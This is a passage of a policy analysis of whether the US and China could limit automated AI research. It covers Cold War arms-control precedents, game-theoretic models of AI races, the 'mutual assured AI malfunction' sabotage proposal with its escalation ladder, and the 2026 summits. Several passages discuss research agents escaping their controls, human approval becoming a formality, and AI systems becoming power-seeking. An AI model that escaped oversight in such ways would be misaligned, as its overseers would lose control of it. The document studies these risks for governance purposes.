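| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Many American officials did | Yes, the United States had a monopoly | Not without inspectors on Soviet soil | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| MIRVs in SALT I, 1972 | Nixon and Kissinger hoped for superiority | Yes, the United States | Flight tests, yes; warheads on deployed missiles, with difficulty | No limit; the Soviet Union caught up |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | It might have been, if it had worked | Neither had an effective national defence | Yes, by satellite | Lasted until 2002, with one serious violation |
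| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No, since both had nuclear weapons | The United States had just stopped; the Soviet Union was expanding | No | Large Soviet violation for about 20 years |

A big prize did not by itself prevent agreement. An effective missile defence would have been worth a great deal, and states still agreed to limit it. The Soviet biological programme shows that a state may break an agreement even when the prize is small. How easily each side could see violations seems to have mattered more than the size of the prize, at least once an agreement was signed. Before that, the main obstacle was a leading state that expected to stay ahead. The leader refused to limit MIRVs, and it offered terms on the atomic bomb that protected its lead.

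Four cases cannot prove this. They all involve the same two rivals, and several causes contributed to each outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on the outcome.

Automated AI research does badly on all three counts, which supports the view that a limit would be unusually hard to agree on. Some officials think the research could be decisive, American companies are ahead, and outsiders can't easily see how a laboratory uses its chips. But the United States leads China by only months, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union had no bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that equal nuclear and conventional power would have made a balanced deal easier to find in 1946, and the United States and China are closer to equal today.

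### Where AI differs

Once a state can retaliate after any attack, additional nuclear weapons are less useful to it. This is partly why the superpowers could accept limits in 1972, when a few hundred more warheads would have changed little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, but Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence implies that there may be such a point for military purposes.

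AI also has much greater commercial value than atomic energy or missile defences had when governments sought to limit them. Nobody in 1946 knew what atomic energy would be worth, and missile defences had no private customers, so governments could restrict both without raising the price of anything people bought. The closest parallel is biology. It has so many peaceful uses that the Biological Weapons Convention had to leave research unrestricted, and the Soviet Union used this as cover for its weapons programme.

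AI progress may also be too fast for traditional diplomacy. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. If AI research became ten times as fast, it would make as much progress in that time as it would in 25 years at today's pace. The two sides would need most of an agreement ready before the acceleration began, when the danger would still look hypothetical to many officials.

In the Cold War, governments paid for the weapons and controlled the people who built them. Private companies now lead AI research, so a limit would have to bind them too. Their employees might help. In 1945 and 1946, scientists from the bomb project campaigned for international control, as AI researchers have done with "Pacing the Frontier". The scientists' support helped make the Acheson-Lilienthal report official policy. But they also had to fight over a domestic law on atomic energy, which Zaidi and Dafoe think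 left them less time for the international plan.

The most important difference is that AI might be dangerous even without a hostile rival, because people could lose control of it. In all four cases, each government mainly feared what the other would do with the weapon. The risk of losing control would give both sides a reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin never had. But that risk is harder to see than the danger of an atomic bomb, which photographs of Hiroshima had made plain. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the risk of AI accidents could seem subtle or even fantastic. The events of July 2026 made the risk more concrete but killed nobody.

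The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a reason to doubt that a shared danger would be enough to restrain states. Soviet leaders continued their biological weapons program after it had killed their own citizens, but the leak was confined to one city and never threatened the leaders personally. They might have decided differently about a weapon that could remove them from power.

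## Terms that could change the incentives

A government that rejects one version of a limit might accept another. Better terms could reduce the advantage of winning the race, make each side more confident that the other is holding back, or make cheating slower and less rewarding. Some proposals would also frighten the rival, a serious drawback when fear is already driving the race.

### Sharing benefits with the trailing state

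The leading state could offer to share some of its discoveries if the trailing state stops its own research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models this deal. In the model, the trailing state gets many of the everyday benefits of AI, so it loses less by being behind, but the leader still wins the final prize.

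In each period of the model, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to "transformative AI", which brings a lasting gain to the state that reaches it and a lasting loss to the other. Under the deal, only the leading state does research, so accidents are about half as frequent. It hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between the states constant. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting without one, which usually means racing.

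Sharing discoveries can keep a rival out of the race when paying it cash would fail. If the leader paid cash, its lead would keep growing until the rival could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then stop paying. The rival would foresee this and refuse the money from the start. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the rival stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

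However, the gap has to be the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the trailing state would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 per period, the leader would no longer share at any gap, because it had less to fear from a race.

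In the model, such deals can survive without verification. In one version, the leader can't see whether its rival is doing secret research. The rival may still comply, because secret research costs money, an accident would expose it, and the rival couldn't openly use what it learned. In another version, the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. In both versions, the deal survives only under some conditions, and only one side is unable to see what the other is doing. These deals work best when transformative AI is probably many discoveries away, so automated AI research would weaken them by bringing it closer.

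Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the superpowers added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear technology. American intelligence had thought several of the objecting countries could build a bomb within a decade. Only nine countries have the bomb today, although about 40 could build one. Scholars disagree about how much the offer of help mattered, and some have found that countries receiving it became more likely to seek weapons. Belfield (2025) proposes similar institutions for AI, based on control of computing power, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

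China would be much harder to satisfy than most of those countries. It has nuclear weapons and is probably only months behind in AI, so it may be too close to the lead to accept second place. The deal also places no limit on the leader, so China would have to trust the United States after the United States had won. A workable agreement would probably have to restrict both states and use shared benefits to compensate the trailing state for what it gives up.

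American officials would object that the shared knowledge could make China more dangerous. Even joint work on safety can advance a rival's dangerous capabilities, though *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* finds that the risk depends heavily on the area. The United States could instead share new medicines, or let Chinese users run a finished model without learning how it works. But these safer gifts have the same weakness as cash, because the United States could cut off access to the model at any time and neither gift would help China resume the race.

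### Limits that wait for a warning sign

A government that doubts an intelligence explosion is coming has little reason to slow down today, but it might promise to slow down if clear signs of one appeared. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" between the United States and China, which would restrict development only when models came close to causing global threats such as loss of control. A network of national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would enforce the rules through controls on computing power that applied equally to both countries, instead of through American export controls.

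The condition makes the treaty easy to sign. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years and someone who expects it in ten can accept the same text, because the second person expects to give up nothing for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet pose catastrophic risks to international security, so a treaty of this kind signed then would not yet have restricted anyone.

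A second condition, that neither state has to stop unless the other does, would increase each side's confidence. In the threshold model of Roussel and colleagues, with two equal rivals and the cost of catastrophe, C, set at 1, a joint pause is worth 0.50 to each state, racing alone 0.57 and a joint race 0.28. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but if a state that discovers cheating is free to race at once, the cheater may end up with 0.28 instead of 0.57. Cheating then has a lower expected value than pausing once the chance of discovery in time exceeds about 24 per cent. For governments with no fear of catastrophe, that threshold would be 72 per cent.

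Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that any voluntary halt would hold. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and without verification each side would assume that the other was continuing in secret. Supporters can answer that control of computing power would make the treaty enforceable. But even with good enforcement, the treaty may start to bind when the leading state is close to the largest advantage it will ever have, which is when its promise will be hardest to keep.

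Governments would therefore have to set the trigger early. In the earlier example of research that speeds itself up, a developer's software took a year to become twice as good as that of a rival who stayed at today's pace, but only four more months to become ten times as good. A trigger at the twofold point would give inspectors and diplomats four months to act before the gap reached tenfold. Governments would also need to agree on a test in advance, since companies now mostly decide for themselves which danger level their models have reached.

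### Forbidding less

A limit is easier to accept if it allows most research to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues single out "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. A ban on only this kind of research would have hardly affected Anthropic in September 2026, when none of its work was fully autonomous. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid far more.

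A narrow limit mainly reduces what a party loses by holding back. It could also reduce the risk of losing control, because people would still approve each new model or major training run. A cap on pace would also shrink the winner's advantage. In the earlier example of a six-month lag, a cap at twice today's pace would hold the software gap to a factor of 3, compared with a factor of 243 at ten times today's pace.

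The drawback is a short breakout time. A laboratory with thousands of agents already doing most of the work could breach the limit by withdrawing their human supervisors, without buying chips or constructing buildings. It could also keep the supervisors and tell them to approve everything. A limit on the computing power used for internal research would give inspectors much more warning, but it would slow down a lot of harmless work, and it is difficult to design a limit that avoids both problems.

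### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead of trust. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a danger to its survival. They think the threatened state will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that if both sides know this, neither has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists between the leading AI powers.

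Their plan has an escalation ladder, so that a state can show how serious it is before doing its worst:

1. It spies on the rival's developers and their devices.
2. It secretly steals models, degrades training runs or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks them physically.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

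Defending against this would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The standoff is meant to allow time for better verification, and they don't expect it to last for decades.

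David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft halt agreement, doubts that a state would know when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), he notes that automation increases gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. And the plan is partly circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

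Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and disrupt it. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

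Spies might also see more than Abecassis thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Anthropic used its own Slack messages to measure how much of its research Claude leads, and an intelligence agency that could read those messages might be able to make a similar estimate. But this depends on poor security, which would also let the agency steal the models.

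In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether an attack would achieve much. A country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, but it can't undo a nuclear strike. Abecassis adds that developers can return to the last good copy of a damaged model. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

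An attacker would also have to fear the response. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American officials expected this, they would ignore the threat of an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misleading because their plan requires disruption before a project succeeds, not retaliation afterwards. This addresses some of the differences Wildeford and Delaney list, such as the difficulty of identifying an attacker, but not the fear of escalation.

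Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different doubt in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its own programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the programme, so the threat of sabotage may give it no reason to stop. In the example of two equal rivals, successful cheating gains 0.07. If sabotage only returned a cheating state to the 0.50 it would have had from a joint pause, the state would lose nothing by trying to cheat.

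A sabotaged state would normally lose something extra, though, such as ruined chips or its rival's willingness to negotiate. If sabotage were 90 per cent certain to succeed, an extra loss of 0.01 of the value of a safe victory would be enough to deter cheating. At 50 per cent the loss would have to exceed 0.07, and at 10 per cent it would have to exceed 0.65. The argument by Rehman and colleagues therefore matters a great deal only if sabotage is unreliable, so the most important doubts are those about how well sabotage works.

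Rehman and colleagues also call the threats "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. They think a race would create the danger of mistaken attacks with or without their plan, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce that danger. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. These are real benefits, but a government that has prepared detailed plans for sabotage may also find it easier to carry them out on weak evidence.

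Delaney later put numbers on the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. The inputs are personal judgements, but the result is high enough to take the plan seriously, though not to depend on it.

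Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that attacks on data centres don't stop improvements in algorithms and chips, which will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. They also fear that governments in a standoff would build AI systems designed to defeat an enemy, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

### Making defeat survivable

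Some critics of MAIM would rather reduce the damage a winner could do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to start a conflict and American progress can continue. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A 2026 RAND report adds that states could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding the resulting disruption.

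Resilience directly reduces the winner's advantage, which in the threshold model makes a joint pause easier to sustain. A state can also start building resilience without its rival's permission, for example by protecting its power grid and backing up important systems.

But resilience conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. A hardened data centre is more difficult to disable, and a rival may suspect that its owner is preparing to race. States could reduce this problem by protecting hospitals, power supplies and nuclear command systems first, and leaving the largest AI data centres exposed. These measures would not help much against an AI system that escaped control and could defeat every defence.

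### Spending a lead on caution

The remaining proposal is to make the lead so large that the leading state can slow down without losing it. Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is the best-known version. The case for it rests partly on the idea that safety work is most useful late in AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons to expect this. Researchers may need very capable systems to study the problems that matter, and those systems could do much of the safety research themselves. A few months of caution just before superintelligence might then be more useful than years of caution now.

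The threshold model gives this some support, since a state with a large lead would pause alone to avoid a much less harmful catastrophe than a state with an equal rival would. This remedy therefore reduces the leader's need for assurance about its rival, and it might work if negotiations failed.

The trailing state sees the same lead as a growing threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that China would wait quietly and then accept American terms. An attempt to build a safe lead could also fail partway. In the threshold model, moderately frightened rivals both race when the gap between them is small, so the country trying to pull ahead might first have to pass through the stage when restraint is hardest for both.

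Stafford and Trager find that a state far enough behind gives up when ordinary advances in AI are worth little. If those advances pay for themselves, the trailing state keeps doing research even when it has almost no chance of winning. AI already earns companies a great deal of money, so China would probably continue even if it were far behind. A leader far enough ahead, however, might see no reason to offer it a deal.

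The leader might not slow down either. In the same example of a six-month lag at ten times today's pace, a leader that paused for five months of safety work while its rival kept going would cut its advantage from 243 times to 2.5 times. Political leaders who had spent years building that lead, and had told voters that national survival depended on it, would have to give up nearly all of it on the advice of their safety researchers.

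The United States could try to reassure China about what it would do with such a lead. Delaney mentions that it could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build systems without this safeguard. But he doubts that any promise would bind a state that nobody could challenge. It would be more credible for the United States to announce in advance the capability at which it would stop, and to let China check that it did. The lead would then be part of an agreement, but China might still refuse one that began by leaving it further behind.

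| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | Makes staying behind less costly; fewer states take risks | The leader still wins the final prize; shared knowledge may strengthen the rival |
| Conditional limits | Lower cost of signing now; neither side has to stop alone | Who judges the danger, and whether the leader stops when it matters |
| Narrow limits | Lower cost of restraint; people keep some control; a cap also shrinks the winner's advantage | Short breakout time; approval may become a formality |
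| Threat of sabotage | Lower chance that racing succeeds; less need for trust | Whether spies notice in time, whether attacks work, and how to avoid war |
| Resilience | Smaller winner's advantage | Loss of control over a very capable system; conflict with the threat of sabotage |
| A wider lead | Less need for the leader to trust its rival | The rival's fear, and the leader's temptation to keep going |

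## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Which of these terms could work depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning and how much it fears losing control. Neither government has published an estimate of either, but their statements and actions in 2026 give some indication. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, and discussed AI in September and November. The two governments have not agreed on any text that limits automated AI research. They have promised only to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

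Public statements are weak evidence of what a government believes. A president can play down a danger to reassure investors, or exaggerate it to slow a rival. Actions that require a government to sacrifice something are better evidence, but there were few in 2026. The clearest were new American restrictions on chips, which were attempts to stay ahead.

### Calls for control and for a slower pace

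In the summer of 2026 Xi said that AI should be "always under human control". According to Daily Sabah, he also called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. China could do all of this at home without giving up any AI research. Xi's phrase is much broader than the rule that Chinese and Western scientists endorsed in Beijing in 2024, which would require a person's approval before an AI system improved itself. A laboratory could claim that its systems were under human control because someone could switch them off, even if those systems did all the work of designing their successors. Xi evidently takes loss of control seriously enough to raise it often, but he has not said what he would give up to prevent it.

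In the United States, the most prominent call for restraint came from the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". These endorsements involve less of a sacrifice than they sound, because evaluators can watch research without slowing it.

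The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, claimed that Amodei's plan was covertly meant to hold China back. Whatever Amodei's motives, the charge has some logic, because a cap on pace that binds both countries equally preserves the leader's advantage. Amodei had also written in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, and Chinese officials who remember that essay could easily read a proposal to slow down together as a proposal that China stay in second place. They might be more interested in a halt at a fixed level of capability, which would let China catch up, but American officials would then object that the limit held their own country back.

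### The September talks

Chinese and American officials discussed AI in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American side. The two governments had held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reports that China objected there to American restrictions on its AI industry.

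Trade negotiators who also handle AI can discuss chips, tariffs and AI risks together, which would be useful if China wanted access to chips in return for restraint. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could then interrupt the talks on AI.

Before the summit, Bessent said the planned hotline was meant to build agreement on the main risks, including AI agents that people can't control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he wanted later talks to cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Both governments have an interest in preventing that spread, and it barely affects their rivalry, because each can keep building more powerful models for itself while trying to keep dangerous ones away from terrorists and criminals. Progress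 on this issue would therefore be weak evidence that either would accept a limit on its own research.

The Washington summit ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round by November. China's State Council published nearly the same wording the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

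The main difference is the name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, so his officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI. The dialogue is therefore not specifically about AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

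### What an incident channel could do

The two governments have not said which incidents they would report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what they would tell each other. In interviews with VOA, specialists suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

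Of these joint steps, Sisson's category comes closest to automated AI research. If the governments adopted it, a laboratory whose research agents escaped their controls might have to tell its government, which would then tell the other government. Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

Such a channel would be most useful for preventing false alarms. In the earlier example of a repeated race, a state that wanted restraint would still race if it thought its rival had begun to cheat. A state could make a similar mistake after a runaway agent attacked a power grid or a government network. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. A direct line could give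 officials time to look for evidence before they retaliated, though it wouldn't prove anything by itself.

The channel would do much less about an intelligence explosion, which might not involve any incident. A laboratory whose research was accelerating smoothly, with its systems apparently doing what people wanted, would have nothing to report. Yet this is when a rival would most want to know what was happening. To find out, it would need regular reports on how much research AI systems were doing, and neither government has offered these.

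### Trump's claim of a long lead

On 26 September, the day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. He also said that the other side wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, and that whoever is ahead should not open up their work to a rival.

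His estimate is several times the four-month lag between open and closed models, which is only a rough measure of the gap between the two countries. The difference matters because a longer lead makes the prize look larger. The table uses the earlier assumption that software improves threefold a year.

| Assumed American lead | Software advantage at today's pace | Software advantage at ten times today's pace |
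|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 39 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 14 million times |

Progress would probably reach some limit before it matched the largest figures, but a government might still imagine progress on that scale. A president who believes the United States has an 18-month lead also has more to lose from a halt that would let China catch up.

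In Roussel and colleagues' threshold model, a long lead should make the leader more willing to pause if its rival does too, because it expects to win without hurrying. Trump draws the opposite conclusion. This may be because the joint pause in the model leaves the lead intact, whereas Trump thinks "brakes" would take it away. If so, he is rejecting a halt, and he might prefer a cap that preserved the American lead. His remark about not opening up is closer to Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far enough ahead stops sharing its discoveries because it no longer fears being overtaken.

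Chan thinks Trump's belief in a large American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results in September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Chan and McGuire are right about how the two governments see their positions, each may see a limit as interrupting a race it expects to win.

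Trump says less about losing control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In November he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. If, purely for illustration, this meant a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe for a state that raced, a joint pause between equal rivals in the threshold model would be stable only if a catastrophe were at least 3.8 times as bad as a safe victory was good. If racing brought as much extra speed as in the main example, the figure would be 38. At the model's usual 15 per cent risk, it is 1.6.

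Even 38 is not very high if the catastrophe is human extinction. Someone who accepted a 1 per cent risk of that and still refused a joint pause would have to value victory enormously or doubt that the rival would honour the agreement. Bessent's remark in September that China would not pause suggests this doubt is at least part of the American position. But Trump may think the risk is far below 1 per cent, in which case better inspections would not change his mind.

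### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the danger

Chinese writing about AI risk pays more attention to the state's own security. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has written about AI's threats to political security, which in China mainly means the Communist Party's hold on power. This fits the Center for American Progress's argument that the party has a selfish reason to fear a system it can't control. But people can also use AI to threaten the party, by spreading banned information or organizing opposition. A government that worried mostly about those uses would want tighter control over its own companies and citizens, and might see little need for a deal with the United States.

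In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading journal of theory and policy, published an article on an intelligence explosion, so the idea has at least reached officials. The article doesn't show that the leadership expects an explosion soon, or that it would respond by holding back. Officials who expected an explosion might instead want to reach one first.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank linked to the state security ministry, has offered the most specific Chinese idea for a limit. He proposes graded response levels, so that governments would not have to agree on a single red line. They could begin with reporting, add inspections as the danger grew, and restrict research only near the top of the scale.

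Graded levels would also let each government put off the hardest decision. A state could agree to the lower levels while giving up almost nothing, then dispute whether its research had reached the next one. If AI research began to accelerate by itself, the time between levels would shrink, and diplomats might still be arguing about one threshold when a laboratory passed the next.

A similar idea appeared in an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, which Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished. After talking to people involved on both sides, its writer suggested three subjects for the November dialogue:

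1. A shared classification of AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines, a list of the information to share and consequences for failing to report.
3. A wider framework in which other countries could take part.

The first two go further than anything the White House has announced. An agreed definition of serious loss of control would give both governments something to measure, and consequences for not reporting would make reporting through the channel obligatory rather than voluntary. The article reports what the talks might cover, though, and is not an official negotiating position. A Chinese participant said the two sides had left specific issues for November because they had very little time in September.

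The third subject would be harder for the United States to accept. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI but wants the United Nations to have the central role. Trump rejects all international regulation of AI. Direct talks are the only arrangement both governments currently support, though for different reasons.

### The Shenzhen meeting

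In a speech on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent tried to describe how the two countries could compete and cooperate at once. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said officials expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He added that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. This leaves room for a wider agreement later, but tests before release would not cover the models that laboratories use internally.

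In September Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. That month he also talked of "joint guardrails". The two November statements suggest that he might accept rules made directly with China while refusing those of an international body. He has not said what the guardrails would restrict, so the phrase could mean anything from a shared test for dangerous models to a cap on research.

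Trump and Xi met later the same day. According to Rediff, the Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

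This understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Joe Biden in November 2024, when both said that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover many more operations, but he didn't say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

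A rule requiring human approval of AI research would raise the same questions. An army can keep a person in the process who approves whatever the machine recommends, and a laboratory could do the same with its research agents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, says that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. If rivalry weakens human control in war, it could also weaken it in a laboratory trying to stay ahead.

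The understanding is nevertheless some evidence of shared fear, since both presidents apparently accept that AI should not make some decisions alone, even where speed brings a military advantage. But they give up little at present, because neither country is known to want machines to start major operations without people. A limit on automated AI research, by contrast, would restrict something American companies already do every day and regard as essential to their progress.

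### After Shenzhen

In the same television interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were reportedly using for cyberattacks. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that he saw no conflict between this and the understanding on military decisions. His argument resembles the earlier example in which each state trusts itself more than its rival and so races for the sake of safety. By that reasoning, evidence that AI is dangerous is a reason to go faster, at least while the danger seems to come mainly from the other country.

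American chip policy is consistent with what he said. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. In the week of the interview, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. These controls cost American companies sales, so they are better evidence than speeches that the government highly values staying ahead.

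Chinese behaviour is harder to interpret. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, an effort he thought was probably years behind. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would presumably want its companies to buy every chip they could get, so giving up computing power now for independence later suggests that Beijing expects a longer contest. But the licence terms might be unattractive, or Chinese companies might be getting chips in other ways. The claim about low orders also comes from an American official with a reason to make the controls look successful.

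On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of using its rules on chips and rented computing to suppress Chinese AI. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that the ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which it said had no factual basis. China had made a similar complaint about restrictions two and a half years earlier, in Geneva. If the United States proposed limits on research but kept its chip controls, Beijing would probably see the proposal as another such measure.

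Some Americans want their government to go much further towards a limit. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay warning that people might lose control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but neither she nor Wang speaks for the Trump administration.

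UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that a second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and that the two sides had prepared the agenda and list of participants in several rounds of talks. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting took place or what it achieved. The table lists what is known about each joint step.

| Joint step in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | Evidence for it | Closest it comes to automated AI research |
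|---|---|---|---|
| New York talks, September | To create an incident channel and meet again by the end of the year | Accounts by officials on both sides | Bessent named uncontrolled agents as a subject for discussion |
| Washington summit, September | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Nearly identical texts from both governments | Accidents during research might count as incidents |
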